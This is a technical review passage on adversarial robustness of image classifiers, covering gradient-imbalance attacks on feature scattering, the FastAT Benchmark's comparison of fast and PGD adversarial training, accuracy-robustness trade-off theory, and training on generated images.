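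The margin decomposition attack handles the two terms of the margin loss, z_max and z_y, separately. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it either raises z_max or lowers z_y, alternating between restarts, and for the remaining 80 it uses the full margin loss. This attack reduced feature scattering's accuracy to 42.2%, compared with 69.4% under PGD. Combining it with a targeted version and two of AutoAttack's components lowered accuracy to 36.3%.

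The margin decomposition attack differs from PGD in its step sizes as well as its loss. It starts with steps of twice the budget and gradually shortens them, whereas the PGD attack took steps of a tenth of the budget. Larger first steps made the new attack noticeably stronger. Two other experiments isolate the effect of the loss better. In the first, Ma and colleagues ran 20-step PGD with the same settings and different losses. Raising z_max alone fooled the feature scattering network more often than the full margin loss did, but fooled a PGD-trained network less often. In the second, they changed the loss in SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and its success rate against feature scattering rose from 28.2% to 45.6%.

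Imbalance may be only part of the explanation. An attack that kept the full margin loss but targeted each wrong class in turn reduced feature scattering's accuracy to 43.4%, almost as low as under margin decomposition. The highest-scoring wrong class can change between steps, and fixing a target stops the attack from switching between classes. Against adversarial interpolation, however, the targeted attack was much weaker than margin decomposition, leaving accuracy at 66.3% rather than 45.1%.

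### Measuring the imbalance

Ma and colleagues measure the problem with a gradient imbalance ratio. They consider only the pixel values for which the two gradients have opposite signs, and sort these by which term is larger. For each group, they add up the absolute values of the combined gradient. With r₁ for the pixel values where z_max dominates and r₂ for those where −z_y dominates, the ratio is

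max( r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁ ).

For example, take an image with four pixel values and these gradients:

| Pixel value | Gradient of z_max | Gradient of −z_y | Sum | Dominant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 4 | 3 | −z_y |
| B | 2 | −5 | −3 | −z_y |
| C | 3 | −2 | 1 | z_max |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | none, since the signs agree |

Here r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 3 + 3 = 6, so the ratio is 6. A ratio of 1 would mean that neither term dominates overall.

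Averaged over 1,000 test images, the ratio was much higher for feature scattering, bilateral training and adversarial interpolation than for PGD training. However, it predicts the size of the error poorly. MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently, had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training, which stops perturbing an image once its loss reaches a threshold. Yet attacking with margin decomposition instead of PGD lowered MART's accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 21 for sensible adversarial training. One reason is that the ratio describes the gradients at a single point, and they can become more balanced as the attack proceeds.

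### Whether label smoothing is the cause

Feature scattering, bilateral training and adversarial interpolation all soften the training labels, and Ma and colleagues identify this as a major cause of the imbalance. Label smoothing trains the network to give all the wrong classes similar scores. In their view, this makes the gradients for those classes small, so the gradient for the correct class dominates.

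They tested the idea by training wide 34-layer networks with and without a smoothing of 0.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 48.1 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 56.9 | 45.3 | 44.7 |
| PGD, with smoothing | 59.1 | 51.2 | 44.5 |

Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD in both cases but gave no protection against margin decomposition. Ma and colleagues report a 1% decrease for PGD training, although the decrease in their figures is only 0.16 points. The imbalance ratio also rose in both cases, more so in ordinary training. This is good evidence that label smoothing can produce the imbalance and make a network look more robust than it is.

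Smoothing accounts for only part of the gap between PGD and margin decomposition for feature scattering, if its effect is the same size there as in PGD training. Smoothing opened a gap of about 7 points in PGD training, while the gap for feature scattering was 27 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that PGD training limits the problem because its perturbations push images towards particular wrong classes and so keep the scores of those classes apart. Feature scattering does not push images this way, which might explain the larger gap. They did not test this by training feature scattering without smoothing.

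Zhang and Wang had compared networks trained with and without smoothing, but they tested them only with PGD. Accuracy was 68.4% with smoothing and 35.3% without it. The 35.3% is close to the 36.6% that AutoAttack later found for the released network. Both are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if smoothing had added about 33 points of apparent robustness and almost no real robustness.

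Ma and colleagues also classed sensible adversarial training and two other methods as imbalanced, but they attribute the imbalance in these methods to techniques other than smoothing. One of the two enlarges the distance between each image and the nearest decision boundary, and the other makes the network's input gradients resemble natural images. These explanations are conjectures, with no comparison like the one for smoothing to support them.

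### Warning signs in the original results

Zhang and Wang's own tables contained signs that their attacks were too weak. The figures below are accuracy in per cent after 20 and 100 attack steps.

| Data | Training | PGD, 20 | PGD, 100 | Margin loss, 20 | Margin loss, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 44.9 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | 70.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 60.6 |
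| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 29.9 | 18.3 | 34.7 | 26.2 |
| SVHN | PGD | 47.9 | 46.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| SVHN | Feature scattering | 62.9 | 52.0 | 61.3 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 22.6 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | 47.2 | 46.2 | 34.6 | 30.6 |

After 20 attack steps, feature scattering's accuracy was 8 points lower with the margin loss than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, and almost 13 points lower on CIFAR-100. For the PGD-trained networks, accuracy under the two losses was within a point. When changing the loss strengthens an attack this much, a third loss may strengthen it further, as the DLR loss later did.

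On SVHN, the number of steps mattered more. Between 20 and 100 steps of PGD, feature scattering's accuracy fell by 11 points, and its lead over PGD training shrank from 15 points to 6. A drop that large means the attack had not converged, so the accuracy at 100 steps is a poor guide to how far it would eventually fall. The effect was milder on CIFAR-10, where feature scattering's accuracy fell by 0.6 points between 10 and 40 steps of PGD and by another 1.7 between 40 and 100, while the PGD-trained network's accuracy had levelled off.

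The result for the network trained on random noise is also suspect. The network classified 29.9% of images correctly under 20-step PGD, although Goodfellow and colleagues had found that noise gives almost no protection. Zhang and Wang kept all other training settings the same for this comparison, including the label smoothing. Ordinary training with smoothing later scored 10.9% under PGD and zero under margin decomposition, which suggests that much of the noise network's score was also an artefact.

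### Why the other checks could not settle the matter

Zhang and Wang tested for masked gradients by transferring adversarial examples from other networks. Their feature scattering network had 89% accuracy on examples made for an ordinary network, a point below its clean accuracy, and about 80% on examples made for a second feature scattering network. They concluded that training had found a genuine solution.

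A transfer test can expose gradient masking if it lowers accuracy more than the direct attack does. If it lowers accuracy less, that is weak evidence of robustness, because perturbations made for an ordinary network may not work on a robust one. The second feature scattering network was a better source, but its gradients probably had the same imbalance, so the attack would have failed to find strong perturbations to transfer.

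Square Attack avoids both problems because it queries the network directly. It reduced accuracy to 59.1%, slightly below the reported figure and lower than the 64.4% left by APGD-CE. Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as a warning sign. Ma and colleagues, however, concluded that feature scattering shows none of these warning signs. In their tests, multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, an unlimited perturbation budget gave 100% success, and 100,000 random samples per image found nothing that PGD had missed. Their gradient-free attack was SPSA, which did slightly worse than PGD, so their conclusion depended on which gradient-free attack they chose.

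Zhang and Wang also plotted the loss around one image, along an adversarial direction and a random one. Such a plot covers only two directions out of 3,072. It can also be misleading along the adversarial direction, because a gradient computed from the loss may point the wrong way. Ma and colleagues found an example in the adversarial interpolation network, where the margin loss stayed flat in the direction that should have lowered the correct class's score but rose steeply in the opposite direction. Yu and colleagues add that a flat loss does not guarantee stable features inside the network, and their attack exploits this weakness.

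### How much robustness remains

The strongest attacks from the four groups used different losses and search methods, but all left feature scattering with between 35.9% and 37.1% accuracy. True robust accuracy may be lower, since some images classified correctly under one attack may be misclassified under another. But the results are so close that another large drop is unlikely. An ordinary network has zero accuracy even under PGD, so one gradient step without labels produces substantial robustness.

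The noise-trained network is a more demanding comparison because it was also trained with label smoothing. Its accuracy was at most 18.3%, about half that of the feature scattering network under much stronger attacks. A better attack on the noise-trained network could only widen this gap. The choice of perturbation therefore matters, and smoothing alone does not explain the remaining robustness.

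It is less clear whether the optimal transport matching helps. Zhang and Wang reported that it raised accuracy by ten points over matching each image to itself, but they measured this with an attack that overstated the full method's accuracy by 24 points. Croce and Hein tested only the full method, so their results can't show how much of the ten-point gain is real.

Feature scattering also kept more clean accuracy than PGD training, free training, YOPO and single-step training. Its released network was 6.6 points more accurate on clean images than single-step training from a random start, and 6.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Someone who cares more about clean images might accept that tradeoff, but the PGD-trained network offers a better one. Compared with feature scattering, it loses under 3 points of clean accuracy and gains over 7 points of robustness.

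Adversarial interpolation, a later method, did no better. The attack of Yu and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 35.1%, slightly below that of feature scattering. All of these retests used CIFAR-10 networks, so the claims for SVHN and CIFAR-100 still rest on the original attacks. On SVHN, 100 steps on the margin loss had already cut the lead over PGD training to 3.5 points.

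## Fast and multi-step training under the same conditions

Croce and Hein used the same attack on every released network, but the networks differed in size, training schedule and many smaller settings. A difference in two networks' scores could therefore come from the training attack or from any of these other choices. Isolating the effect of the training attack requires training a network with each method while keeping the other choices the same.

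### How much the training settings matter

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the CIFAR-10 settings behind 21 adversarial training methods. Training runs lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batches held between 32 and 256 images. Some researchers set weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, to 0.0001, and others set it to 0.0002 or 0.0005.

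Pang and colleagues then trained networks against PGD, changing one setting at a time. In a wide 34-layer network, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under ten-step PGD from 49.5% to 56.6%, while clean accuracy stayed close to 86%. The table compares this effect with those of other changes, using percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. The last two rows come from an 18-layer network and the others from wide 34-layer networks.

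| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 46.4 | 52.2 |
| Weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| Doubling the network's width | 52.2 | 53.3 |
| TRADES instead of PGD training | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| SGD instead of AdamW (rules for updating the weights) | 42.4 | 48.5 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 48.5 | 49.2 |

A small change in weight decay therefore had a larger effect than switching to TRADES. The effect of one setting can also depend on another. When Pang and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 512 images, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 56.6% to 50.2%. When they also raised the learning rate in proportion, it fell only to 55.5%.

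Weight decay helps to explain the conflicting results for TRADES. The original TRADES code used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for the PGD network that matched it. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, TRADES did better than PGD training under AutoAttack when both used the same weight decay, by 2.2 points at 0.0002 and 1.6 points at 0.0005. But PGD training at 0.0005 reached 52.2%, while TRADES at 0.0002 reached 50.9%, so a difference in weight decay can hide TRADES's modest advantage.

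The same setting also helps some methods more than others. Increasing the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points for PGD training, 1.4 for free training and 1.1 for single-step training from a random start. PGD training's lead over single-step training on the same wide network therefore grew from 5.7 to 8.1 points. The comparison is still unequal, because the PGD networks trained for 110 epochs and the single-step ones for 15.

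Zhang and Wang trained their feature scattering network with a weight decay of 0.0002 for 200 epochs and did not stop early. Mądry and colleagues did the same, so the gap of more than seven points between their released networks must have other causes. The learning-rate schedule may be one cause. Zhang and Wang first reduced the learning rate at epoch 60 instead of epoch 100, which left more time for robust overfitting.

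### One recipe for every method

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Chao Pan and Xin Yao rewrote more than twenty methods in a single codebase and trained them all with the same settings. They used an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet. Every run lasted 100 epochs, with batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a cyclic learning rate.

Public leaderboards allow training on additional or generated images, which makes it hard to tell whether a high score comes from the training method or from the data. Pan and Yao excluded such images. They also set aside 1,000 training images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on those images under ten-step PGD.

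The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three random seeds, with accuracy in per cent. FGSM-RS-CS is a version of random-start training designed to converge more smoothly, and SSAT is the single-step method that Kim, Lee and Lee based on their account of distorted decision boundaries.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 54.2 | 50.49 | 117 |
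| NuAT | 81.0 | 54.6 | 50.10 | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 56.0 | 49.99 | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7 | 55.8 | 49.89 | 44 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5 | 53.1 | 48.64 | 30 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 52.9 | 47.99 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 53.1 | 47.77 | 32 |
| Free | 75.2 | 48.8 | 44.34 | 33 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.4 | 46.3 | 44.33 | 116 |
| Single step, random start | 77.7 | 48.3 | 43.09 | 32 |
| SSAT | 84.8 | 51.5 | 38.33 | 35 |

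Single-step training has improved considerably since 2020. N-FGSM took about as long as the random-start method of Wong and colleagues, scored almost five points higher, and varied much less between runs. Free training took as long as N-FGSM but was more than three points less robust.

### Which PGD baseline to use

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. Whether this holds depends on which of their two PGD baselines is used. Of the 19 fast methods they tested on CIFAR-10, 14 beat PGD training without weight averaging under AutoAttack and free training tied with it, but none beat PGD training with weight averaging.

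PGD-AT with weight averaging is the fair comparison, because the fast methods used averaging too. Pan and Yao state that they applied weight averaging and a label smoothing of 0.4 to every method, but this cannot be right for the plain PGD baseline, which they list separately from "PGD-AT with weight averaging". Memory use supports the conclusion that only the plain PGD run lacked averaging. On CIFAR-10, that run needed at most 1.30 GB, while every other method needed at least 1.39 GB, a difference large enough to hold a second copy of the network's weights. Pan also compared the current and averaged weights of the benchmark's collapsed single-step runs, so those runs must have kept an average.

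Averaging added 6.2 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and about 1% to its running time. The fast methods therefore appeared to lead only because one baseline was trained without it. NuAT finished 0.39 points behind PGD training with averaging, and LIET 0.50 behind. With three runs each, these gaps are about three and four times their standard errors, respectively, so they are probably real but very small.

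The benchmark's plain PGD baseline also looks weak compared with other experiments. Pang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network against PGD with the same weight decay and no averaging, and it reached 48.5% under AutoAttack, four points more than the benchmark's. You and Lee's PGD network, also with 18 layers, reached 48.3%. N-FGSM and GradAlign beat the benchmark's plain PGD network by more than three points, but neither would have beaten these two.

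The learning-rate schedule may be part of the reason. Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate sharply near the end of training, while the benchmark lowers it gradually. Rice and colleagues had found that PGD training reached a lower peak with gradual schedules. If so, the benchmark's shared recipe suits some methods better than others.

A technique applied to every method can still help some more than others, although Pan and Yao argue that averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because they apply to all of them. Weight decay helped PGD training three times as much as it helped single-step training in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Label smoothing raised feature scattering's PGD score by 33 points but barely changed PGD training's. Averaging may also give collapse-prone methods an extra benefit, because the averaged weights can stay robust after the current ones have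 failed.

Pan and Yao don't state how many attack steps their PGD training used, but the running times suggest six or seven. Plain FGSM training needs two forward-backward passes per update and took 33 minutes. PGD training took 116 minutes, which corresponds to about seven passes, or six attack steps and one weight update. Seven steps would also fit, because a pass that computes only the pixel gradient can be slightly faster than one that updates the weights. Ten steps would need eleven passes and about 183 minutes, so the benchmark probably used fewer steps than Rice and colleagues did.

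### Results on harder datasets

CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have more classes, and every method is less robust on them. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, with training time for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.90 | 19.77 | 476 |
| LIET | 26.64 | 19.88 | 191 |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29 | 19.55 | 187 |
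| FGSM-RS-CS | 26.20 | 18.74 | 167 |
| GradAlign | 25.37 | 17.87 | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 24.86 | 18.79 | 136 |
| Free | 21.76 | 13.51 | 138 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 21.44 | 17.04 | 476 |
| Single step, random start | 21.42 | 16.33 | 135 |
| SSAT | 18.83 | 11.94 | 158 |
| NuAT | 14.41 | 10.20 | 255 |

On CIFAR-100, averaged PGD training was again slightly ahead of every fast method. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET was 0.11 points ahead of averaged PGD training, the only case in the benchmark where a single-step method beat the stronger PGD baseline. The difference is no larger than its standard error, so the two methods are better described as equal, though LIET took only 40% as long. Pan's later method leads averaged PGD training on both datasets, but he tuned it separately for each.

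Pan and Yao report that the methods rank in broadly the same order on different datasets. Their results support this for most methods but not all. For the 20 methods they tested on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the rank correlation between AutoAttack scores on the two datasets is only 0.43, but it rises to 0.94 when four methods are excluded.

Three of the four did much worse on the harder dataset. NuAT was the best fast method on CIFAR-10 and the least robust of all on Tiny-ImageNet. GAT, an earlier method from the same group, and FGSM-PCO, which treats preventing collapse as a bilevel problem, both scored above 48% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, they scored about 11%, below plain FGSM training at 14.9%. ELLE moved the other way, mainly because its CIFAR-10 average included a failed run. For someone choosing a method for a new dataset, a CIFAR-10 ranking is therefore little help in judging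 whether the method belongs to the stable majority.

### Where PGD scores mislead

SSAT is the benchmark's clearest case of PGD greatly overestimating a network's robustness. On CIFAR-10, it kept 51.5% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, five points more than PGD training without averaging. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 38.3%, six points below the same baseline. This 13-point drop is more than three times that of averaged PGD training. More PGD steps would probably not have revealed the weakness, since going from 10 to 50 steps lowered SSAT's accuracy by less than one point.

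The ranking of the best methods also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the single-step methods LIET and FGSM-PGI led averaged PGD training by 1.8 and 1.7 points under 50-step PGD, but both trailed it under AutoAttack. Although their networks are still robust, unlike a collapsed one, PGD overstates their robustness by about six points, compared with under four for averaged PGD training.

The same thing can happen within multi-step training. Pang and colleagues tested a variant that stops attacking each training image soon after the network misclassifies it. Accuracy fell only from 53.6% to 53.2% under ten-step PGD, but from 48.5% to 46.0% under AutoAttack. Heavy label smoothing had a similar but milder effect. On the wide 34-layer network, increasing the smoothing from 0.1 to 0.4 raised PGD accuracy by 0.75 points but left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged.

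Pang and colleagues recommend a smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 and warn that smoothing can mask gradients. The benchmark uses 0.4, well above that range, and also selects its checkpoint using ten-step PGD. If a network's gradients become masked late in training, its PGD score can rise as its real robustness falls, and the benchmark would then select a bad checkpoint. Using a stronger attack to select the checkpoint would reduce this risk but require more computation during training.

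### Robustness for a given amount of computation

It is more useful to identify the methods that no other method beats on both time and robustness, and to measure how much robustness each additional minute of training adds. Dividing accuracy by training time would be a poor way to rank the methods, because plain FGSM training, with 37.3% accuracy in 33 minutes, would score more than twice as high as averaged PGD training.

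On CIFAR-10, five methods in *FastAT Benchmark* pass this test: FGSM-RS-CS, FGSM-UAP, LIET, NuAT and averaged PGD training. FGSM-RS-CS is the fastest. LIET takes 13 minutes longer than FGSM-RS-CS and scores 1.35 points higher under AutoAttack, or about ten minutes per additional point. Averaged PGD training takes 74 minutes longer than LIET and scores half a point higher, or almost 150 minutes per additional point.

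The time saving is similar on Tiny-ImageNet. N-FGSM took 136 minutes, and LIET took 55 minutes longer and scored 1.1 points higher. Averaged PGD training took nearly five hours longer than LIET without improving on its score. GradAlign had the worst trade-off between training time and robustness, since it took longer than PGD training and was less robust than N-FGSM.

These comparisons hold the number of epochs constant, not the amount of computation. In the 43 minutes that LIET takes for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, averaged PGD training could complete about 37. The benchmark includes no shorter PGD runs, so its score after a full schedule of that length is unknown. Wong and colleagues' seven-step network was well ahead of their single-step one after only 40 epochs, so a shorter schedule might lower PGD training's score only slightly. The time saved by the fast methods could likewise go toward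 training a larger network. The benchmark therefore shows that single-step training takes less computation for the same number of epochs, but not which method is best for a fixed amount of GPU time.

Searching for good settings can also cancel the time saved by fast training. On CIFAR-10, LIET is 2.7 times as fast as averaged PGD training, so three runs to find its settings would take longer than one PGD run.

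### Who ran the comparison, and what it leaves out

Chao Pan, the benchmark's first author, is also the first author of *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, which introduced LIET, and of the paper that introduced FGSM-UAP and its two variants. Yao co-authored both papers. Pan and Yao therefore had a stake in four of the 19 fast methods in the benchmark, including the one with the best overall results.

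Pan, Wu and colleagues also proposed one of the test attacks, the CR attack, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025). It temporarily relaxes the limits on the input while searching for an adversarial example. The attack does not appear to favour their own methods. On CIFAR-10, its scores were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's for every method except ELLE, and LIET scored slightly lower under it than under AutoAttack. It was weaker than AutoAttack on networks that had probably masked their gradients, leaving ELLE with 39.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 32.5% under AutoAttack. It therefore adds little as an independent check.

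A subtler bias could come from the settings that remain specific to each method, such as the weight of a penalty. Researchers usually know their own methods best, and the recipe may resemble the one they used to develop those methods. NuAT's lead over LIET on CIFAR-10 is some evidence against a strong bias, because a different group developed NuAT. Pan and Yao also released their code and results, so other researchers can check their choices.

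The benchmark represents multi-step training only by PGD. It omits TRADES, which beat PGD training in Pang and colleagues' experiments once both had the same weight decay. TRADES led by at least 1.6 points under AutoAttack, more than the gap between the best fast methods and averaged PGD training. The fast methods' near-tie with PGD therefore does not mean that they nearly match the best multi-step training. *SORA* includes TRADES in a separate comparison of 11 single-step and three multi-step methods. It also includes ATAS, the adaptive-step method from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, which Pan and Yao left out.

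Feature scattering, bilateral training, adversarial interpolation and YOPO are also absent from the methods listed in the paper and on the *FastAT Benchmark* project page. The best evidence about feature scattering still comes from attacks on Zhang and Wang's released network, which show how robust that network is but not how the method would perform with early stopping, weight averaging and a higher weight decay. The benchmark's label smoothing of 0.4 is close to the 0.5 that Zhang and Wang used. Training with feature scattering for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 would take roughly 40 minutes, at about 2⅓ passes per update.

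## What robustness costs in accuracy on ordinary images

In *FastAT Benchmark*, networks trained with PGD or the strongest single-step methods classified 79% to 86% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. An ordinary network gets about 95% right, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks. Some researchers think that part of this loss of accuracy is inherent in the task and that no training method could avoid it. Others attribute the loss to too little data, network capacity or computation, in which case more of these should reduce it.

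### A conflict between strong and weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the correct label with probability p, for example 95%, and the opposite label otherwise.
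- Each of d weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is η for class +1 and −η for class −1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which leaves the classifier right only 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

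The proof that no classifier can escape this choice is short. Take a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, and the classifier makes mistakes on at most 1%, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where the two disagree in this way. Now the attacker takes the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right, and reverses the weak ones. The result is indistinguishable from an input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, and is now mistaken. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 20% of 95%, or 19%. In general, a clean accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to

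pδ/(1 − p).

With p at 95%, the limit is 76% for a clean accuracy of 96%, and 95% for a clean accuracy of 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. An ordinary linear classifier for MNIST gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave them none. An ordinary classifier restricted to the well-correlated pixels was robust without adversarial training, and adding the other pixels made it more accurate but less robust. In a separate experiment, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on the full datasets. This is evidence against attributing the loss to a shortage of data, although the experiment could not go beyond the size of the datasets.

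*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds that smaller perturbations tend to fool the more accurate ones. According to its fitted formula, the perturbation needed to fool a network shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The paper suggests that this happens because a network must respond to finer differences, such as those between dog breeds, to become more accurate. But a correlation across existing classifiers is weak evidence about what adversarial training could achieve.

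People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly, which suggests that real images contain enough strong features for both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

### Two kinds of error

TRADES makes the balance between accuracy and robustness adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an exact division of the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get the network to misclassify:

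robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attack within the budget can push across its decision boundary. On RobustBench, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. The TRADES network, tested at a slightly smaller budget, has a natural error of 15.1%, about two points higher, and a boundary error of 31.8%, about 11 points lower.

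For more than two classes, the TRADES loss is

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ),

where f now gives the class probabilities. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the clean answer was correct, so it doesn't use the label.

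The weight β sets the balance between the clean loss and the KL term. Suppose one network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.8 on a clean image and 0.6 after an attack, while another gives it 0.6 both times. The first network has a clean loss of 0.22 and a KL term of 0.09, and the second has a clean loss of 0.51 and a KL term of zero. The first network has the lower total loss when β = 1, at 0.31 against 0.51, but its total rises to 0.68 when β = 5, so training then pushes toward the less confident but steadier network.

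*THAT* (2021) describes a weakness of this penalty on datasets with many classes, where a dominant share of the TRADES objective comes from classes with a probability near zero, which hardly matter to the prediction.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues also give an example of an unavoidable trade-off. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between strips of width ε. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can move any input into a strip of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a robust error of only 50%.

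The example depends on the classes touching. If inputs of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, both parts of the error can be zero, so dividing the error this way does not by itself imply a trade-off.

### The argument from too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) analyses a model in which extra data removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy. In a simple version, each of the d input values is a mean of +1 or −1 plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the means have opposite signs in the two classes. A linear classifier can be built by reversing the signs of the training examples in the second class, averaging all the examples, and using the result as the weights.

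With 10,000 input values and σ = 5, one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The score of a new input averages 10,000 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it almost never falls below zero. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 41,000. An attacker can lower any linear score by ε times that sum. With ε = 0.5, the score drops by about 20,000, which is enough to reverse nearly every answer.

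Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in the weights from 5 to 1. The weights' absolute values then add up to about 12,000, and the attack lowers the score by only 6,000, so the classifier resists it. One example is enough for ordinary learning even when the noise grows with the fourth root of d. The number of examples needed to average out the noise grows with the square of the noise, so robust learning requires a number of examples that grows with √d, according to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023).

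The two models lead to opposite conclusions because their useful features differ in size relative to the attacker's budget. In the second model, each value has a mean of 1 and the attacker can change it by 0.5, so every feature remains useful under attack once the network has learned it accurately. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the weak features have a mean of 0.03 and the attacker can change them by 0.06, so more data can't make them robust. Natural images probably contain both kinds of feature, and neither model gives their proportions.

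*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examines how well separated the classes are. With a budget of 8/255, an attack can change each pixel value by up to that amount, so it can't turn two images into the same image if they differ by more than 16/255 in at least one value. If every pair of images from different classes differs by that much, some classifier can label all of the images correctly and keep those labels under any allowed attack. The loss of accuracy would then come from training methods that fail to find such a classifier.

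Separation between the images in a dataset does not guarantee that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new images. In Tsipras and colleagues' data model, two inputs of opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, far more than the 2ε = 0.12 needed to keep their perturbation ranges from overlapping. Any realistic sample from the model would therefore be well separated, yet the trade-off between accuracy and robustness provably holds for new inputs. Even if some classifier is perfect on the dataset, it may be useless on other images.

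### Training on generated images

If the data argument is correct, training on more images should raise clean and robust accuracy together. An early test used real photographs as the additional images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reproduces the RobustBench rankings of the time, in which a wide 70-layer network had 85.3% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy without the additional images, and 91.1% and 65.9% with them.

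Suitable photographs are not always available, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* describes how this works for CIFAR-10:

1. A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 generates images of a requested class, and that class becomes the label.
2. Each training batch mixes original and generated images. With a million generated images, 30% of the batch is original.
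3. The network trains with TRADES on the mixed batches. An epoch still contains 50,000 images, so a larger collection of generated images does not make it longer.

The table shows the best results in per cent for a wide 28-layer network trained for 400 epochs.

| Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 54.4 |
| 100,000 | 88.2 | 58.9 |
| 500,000 | 90.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 91.1 | 63.4 |
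| 50 million | 91.2 | 64.5 |

Clean accuracy rose by almost seven points and robust accuracy by ten, with the same architecture and number of epochs. Most of the gain came from the first half million images. After that, the network seemed to be the limit. Training it for 2,400 epochs with larger batches and 20 million generated images raised clean accuracy to 92.4% and robust accuracy to 67.3%. A 70-layer network with 50 million generated images reached 93.3% and 70.7%.

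Robust accuracy also depended on the quality of the generated images, measured by FID, a score for how far their distribution is from that of real images, where lower is better. Robust accuracy was 63.4% with images that had an FID of 1.8, and 57.8% with images that had an FID of 35.5, which was still higher than with no generated images.

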